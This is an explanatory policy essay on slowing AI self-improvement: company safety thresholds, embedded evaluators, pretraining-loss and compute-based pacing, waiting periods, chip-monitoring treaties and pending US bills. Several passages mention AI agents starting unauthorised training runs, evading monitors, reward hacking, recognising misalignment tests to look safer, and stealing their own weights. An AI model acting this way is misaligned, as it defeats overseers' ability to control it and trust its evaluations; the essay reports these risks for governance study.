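Even if people still decide what counts as an improvement, they can lose control if nothing requires them to stop and check. A company that finishes a new model every few weeks needs a rule, written in advance, for when to hold one back, and outsiders need a way to find out whether the company followed it.

### If a model can do this, the company must do that

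Most frontier developers have written if-then commitments. Each company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises to put certain safeguards in place before further developing or releasing a model that has it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction.

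Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these commitments to the first version of a software product. They are often vague, and companies describe them as preliminary, because a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He suggested that critics should complain less about the lack of rigour and instead watch how often companies revise the rules and whether they settle the open questions. This is a fair defence of a first draft, but a company can also revise a rule just before it would restrict what the company does.

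Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined soon afterwards, is the main example. Its original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It may have had a respectable motive, since in Conitzer's game a player who stops alone may gain nothing if the rival carries on. Still, the change let Anthropic decide at each threshold how cautious it could be.

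Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D is a doubling of the pace of progress. In November the company said it had met the threshold in expectation. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' assessment, thought the company was already past it. Acting on an expectation is sensible, because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's policy still calls for better security and closer monitoring at that point, but not for a halt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, which it has rated "high" for self-improvement on its own scale.

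### Two thresholds and an unanswered question

A company can follow its safety policy and still put safeguards in place too late. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If a company needs 24 months to secure its models, and its policy triggers that work only 12 months before the danger arrives, it will finish a year too late.

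Their paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts, and its contributors work at both Chinese and Western institutions. They agreed on two thresholds. A developer reaches the first when AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

Anthropic may already be close to the point where giving up its AI agents would slow it as much as laying off half its staff. On METR's estimates, it now works at about 1.9 times its old pace and would work at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so giving up the agents would cut its current pace by 38%. Laying off half the staff would cut it by 50% if progress were proportional to the number of staff, but only by 29% if progress rose with the square root of that number, as it might if researchers often duplicate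 each other's work. Which loss is larger therefore depends on how much an extra researcher adds, which nobody has measured well.

Clymer and colleagues say that, before that point, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They say developers should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for instance by starting a training run nobody authorised.

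Agents cross the second threshold when they could quickly become able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Quickly" means within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, developers should be telling their governments promptly about catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They should also be able to stop spies, insiders and the AI itself from stealing the software. Clymer and colleagues accept that agents may never cross this threshold.

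Clymer and colleagues offer both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing either one obliges nobody to act. They were responding to a call by international scientists for a red line that would bar AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what would make such approval meaningful.

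Their own recommendations come close to an answer. Developers should understand how they built a system, beyond knowing the facts about it, and should not let AI assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. A company that lets Claude review Claude's code would have trouble meeting this demanding standard. Meeting it would give the person who signs off the necessary information and competence, but not more time or the authority to refuse when the rest of the company wants to go on.

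### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company should give a team of outsiders the kind of access employees have. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors work inside some banks. Amodei called it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

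Anthropic brought in six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

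Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will see more and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories of the White House accord on independent evaluation.

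METR's new terms are better than those of the assessment that Anthropic heavily redacted, but it isn't clear that they would have fixed that report. The basic difficulty, as CNA describes it, is that a company's trade secrets can also be evidence about its risks. A method that makes training much faster, for example, is both. Redaction therefore tends to remove the most important information, even if everybody acts in good faith.

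Readers must then trust the evaluator instead of the evidence, so it matters who chooses the evaluator, and at present the companies do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for evaluators, including holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Bank supervisors, by contrast, get access by law, and a bank cannot replace a supervisor it dislikes.

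Six people is also a very small team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that such a team would spend most of its capacity just keeping up. Anthropic's own figures support this. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the company's monitors examined more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Reviewing the blocked decisions at ten minutes each would take six people almost 15 working weeks, and they would still not have looked at anything the monitors missed. If they reviewed only a sample, they could miss a rare and serious case.

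Mowshowitz calls the commitment to embedded evaluators excellent but thinks the companies have stopped short of giving them full employee-like access. He also asks what would make a company act on an audit. An evaluator who finds something alarming can publish it, which is a real penalty for a company with customers and shareholders, but cannot stop a training run.

Evaluators in one company also cannot see what happens in the others. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports from all frontier developers to officials and outside auditors. Some figures would show whether an intelligence explosion is likely, such as how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and others would show whether one has begun, such as the share of research contributions that comes from AI. Companies would also report how they decide to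 use a new model more widely internally, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong.

Companies could produce much of this now. Anthropic calculated, for example, that safety work took 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week of July. A single week is a poor guide to the year, and the company decides what counts as safety work, so Chan and colleagues want standard definitions and outside checks.

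### What to measure in a slowdown

Companies that agree to slow down need a shared measure of progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over a large amount of text, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 40% the loss would be 0.92. Under his proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

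Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when a model learns by reward to write code or solve scientific problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives the comparison for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch AI's index.

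| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

A limit on pretraining could also make models less safe, because companies would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, where models pick up reward hacking. Anthropic's models did better on its automated tests for misalignment as the scale of pretraining increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise such tests, so the larger ones may look safer than they are.

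Companies could also cheat on the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, even though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might struggle to detect a subtler one, such as a switch to a different training objective.

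Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what they call overhang. If a limit covers only finished models, companies will keep discovering better algorithms and storing them up. When the limit ends, or if somebody steals the algorithms, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They still support the proposal because the delay gives people time and companies might lift the limit only gradually. That seems right as long as people use the time. If they don't, they will face the same models later, and those models will arrive faster.

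Kaplan prefers to combine several measures. He would test the abilities of finished models, test directly whether they can evade monitors, track how much AI speeds up research, bring in outside auditors, and make companies wait before they use a new model to build its successor. This combination is harder to game than a single number, but it also gives a company more room to argue about whether it has reached the limit.

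### Why computing power is an imperfect measure

Lawmakers have mostly used the computing power that goes into training a model to decide which models to regulate, because training a large model takes a lot of it. California's SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that a 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

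Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations instead. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's proposed law, which would apply only to developers who also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Anthropic expects regulators to eventually replace such thresholds with tests of ability, and they may need to do so soon. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 months, roughly the current rate, it falls tenfold in 15 months. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would then need 10^25, and would fall below the new threshold too.

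Measuring how a company uses its computing power may work better than measuring how much one model consumed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. They would then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. In an example disclosure, that share falls from about 66% to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to work on something more durable.

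In the full version of the proposal, companies log every job on their chips, including the user, the model and the data. Dean and Larsen admit that basic audits would not stop a determined cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%, exceeding the 15% cap by two fifths. Someone also has to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and safety research often improves models as a side effect.

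### Waiting before the next model

Amodei's second essay, from late November, proposes a law that would bar a company for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. He compares the restriction to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which he admits is much shorter than the period he wants the law to require.

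Waiting before handing research over to a stronger system does not necessarily make handovers less frequent. Suppose again that each handover carries a 5% chance of losing control for good, and that a company finishes a model every 30 days. After a year and 12 handovers, the chance of still having control is 54%. If all training stopped during a 90-day wait, the company would make only three handovers a year, and the chance would be 86%. But if the company kept training with its older models, a new model would still join the research every month, each 90 days late. The wait would then help only if people used it to find out what was wrong with the model and so reduced the 5% risk.

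Outsiders also can't check a company's private delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training run or will see the day it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capabilities work and what is exempt as safety work. Despite distrust of the company's motives, the article concludes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the 26 October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law was a better check on the delay than any AI policy.

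### One company's pause and a joint one

A company that pauses alone does not slow anyone else, and its rivals cannot be sure that it has stopped. A verified joint pause would solve both problems, but it needs every developer near the frontier to take part.

Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism loosely modelled on the treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could count missiles and watch the two countries destroy them. A similar mechanism for AI would be hard to achieve because inspectors can't count algorithms that way.

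The best substitute is to monitor AI chips. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would limit the scale of training and have inspectors track the chips and how people use them. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would instead let countries safely publish their algorithmic advances, because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips big enough to exploit them. Progress would then have to continue fast enough to stay ahead of whatever somebody could build on unmonitored chips.

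backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure about its computing power badly weakens this plan, since unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and needs around 45 megawatts. Inspectors could probably find that. A run of 10^25 takes 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which somebody could hide in an ordinary industrial building. At the current rate of improvement, 15 months separate the two.

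Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones probably used more than 10^26. This is a good reason to keep counting chips for now. A hidden cluster would also have to supply computing power for experiments and for running the developer's automated researchers. Chips remain the easiest thing to verify, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, and a treaty that takes years to negotiate might start with the wrong limits.

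Chan and colleagues recommend building the verification tools before anybody agrees to a treaty. They also recommend building ways to pause particular research jobs inside a data centre. Governments have taken one small step, a hotline between the US and China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September and Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't verify anything, but officials could use it to explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack.

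### Objections to slowing down

Critics say that a slowdown rewards whoever ignores it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. This is a strong argument against relying on one company to slow down, but a weaker one against a law, which would bind Google too. A US law would not bind China, but ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone without losing its lead, because China relies on American progress.

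Others fear that rules will protect the companies that help to write them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large developers can afford many lawyers and will "close the club behind them". Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small companies, which addresses part of this concern. Limits on speed also hurt leaders more than followers, who get time to catch up. Requiring newcomers to get a licence before training a large model would be a more serious barrier.

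Le Pogam's other complaint is harder to answer. He says Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Chan and colleagues share the concern and give the example of a government that slows research at every company except a favoured one. That would give the strongest AI to one company and its political friends, which is what someone plotting to seize power would want. A law could reduce the danger by tying the power to slow research to published tests and letting courts review each decision, though courts may be too slow to help.

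Delay also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A one-year delay would lose 2% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. People who are dying now would reasonably weigh this differently. But a rule about building successors need not restrict the use of existing models, and under Larsen and Dean's cap, companies would have more computing power to serve customers.

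Some people think these measures are far too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control." Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

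### The bills in Congress

Amodei no longer thinks companies can do this voluntarily. He wants a federal law that requires a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally. The law would also require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and limits on abilities that advance faster than safety. It would let regulators block training runs as well as releases, and let states pass stricter laws.

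The record of Amodei's company, Anthropic, is less consistent on this. According to Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, regardless of what its chief executive writes in his essays. OpenAI published its own proposal for limiting superintelligence on the day of Amodei's second essay. The proposal relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role.

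*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, describes three main proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. As of 6 December 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluate models, without binding federal safety standards |
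| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast abilities grow |

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have also introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. All of these bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

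Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government control the pace directly, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If the next Congress passed it in its first week, those measures would start in mid-2028. By then, at the pace METR measured, Anthropic would have made further progress that would have taken almost three years at its old rate.
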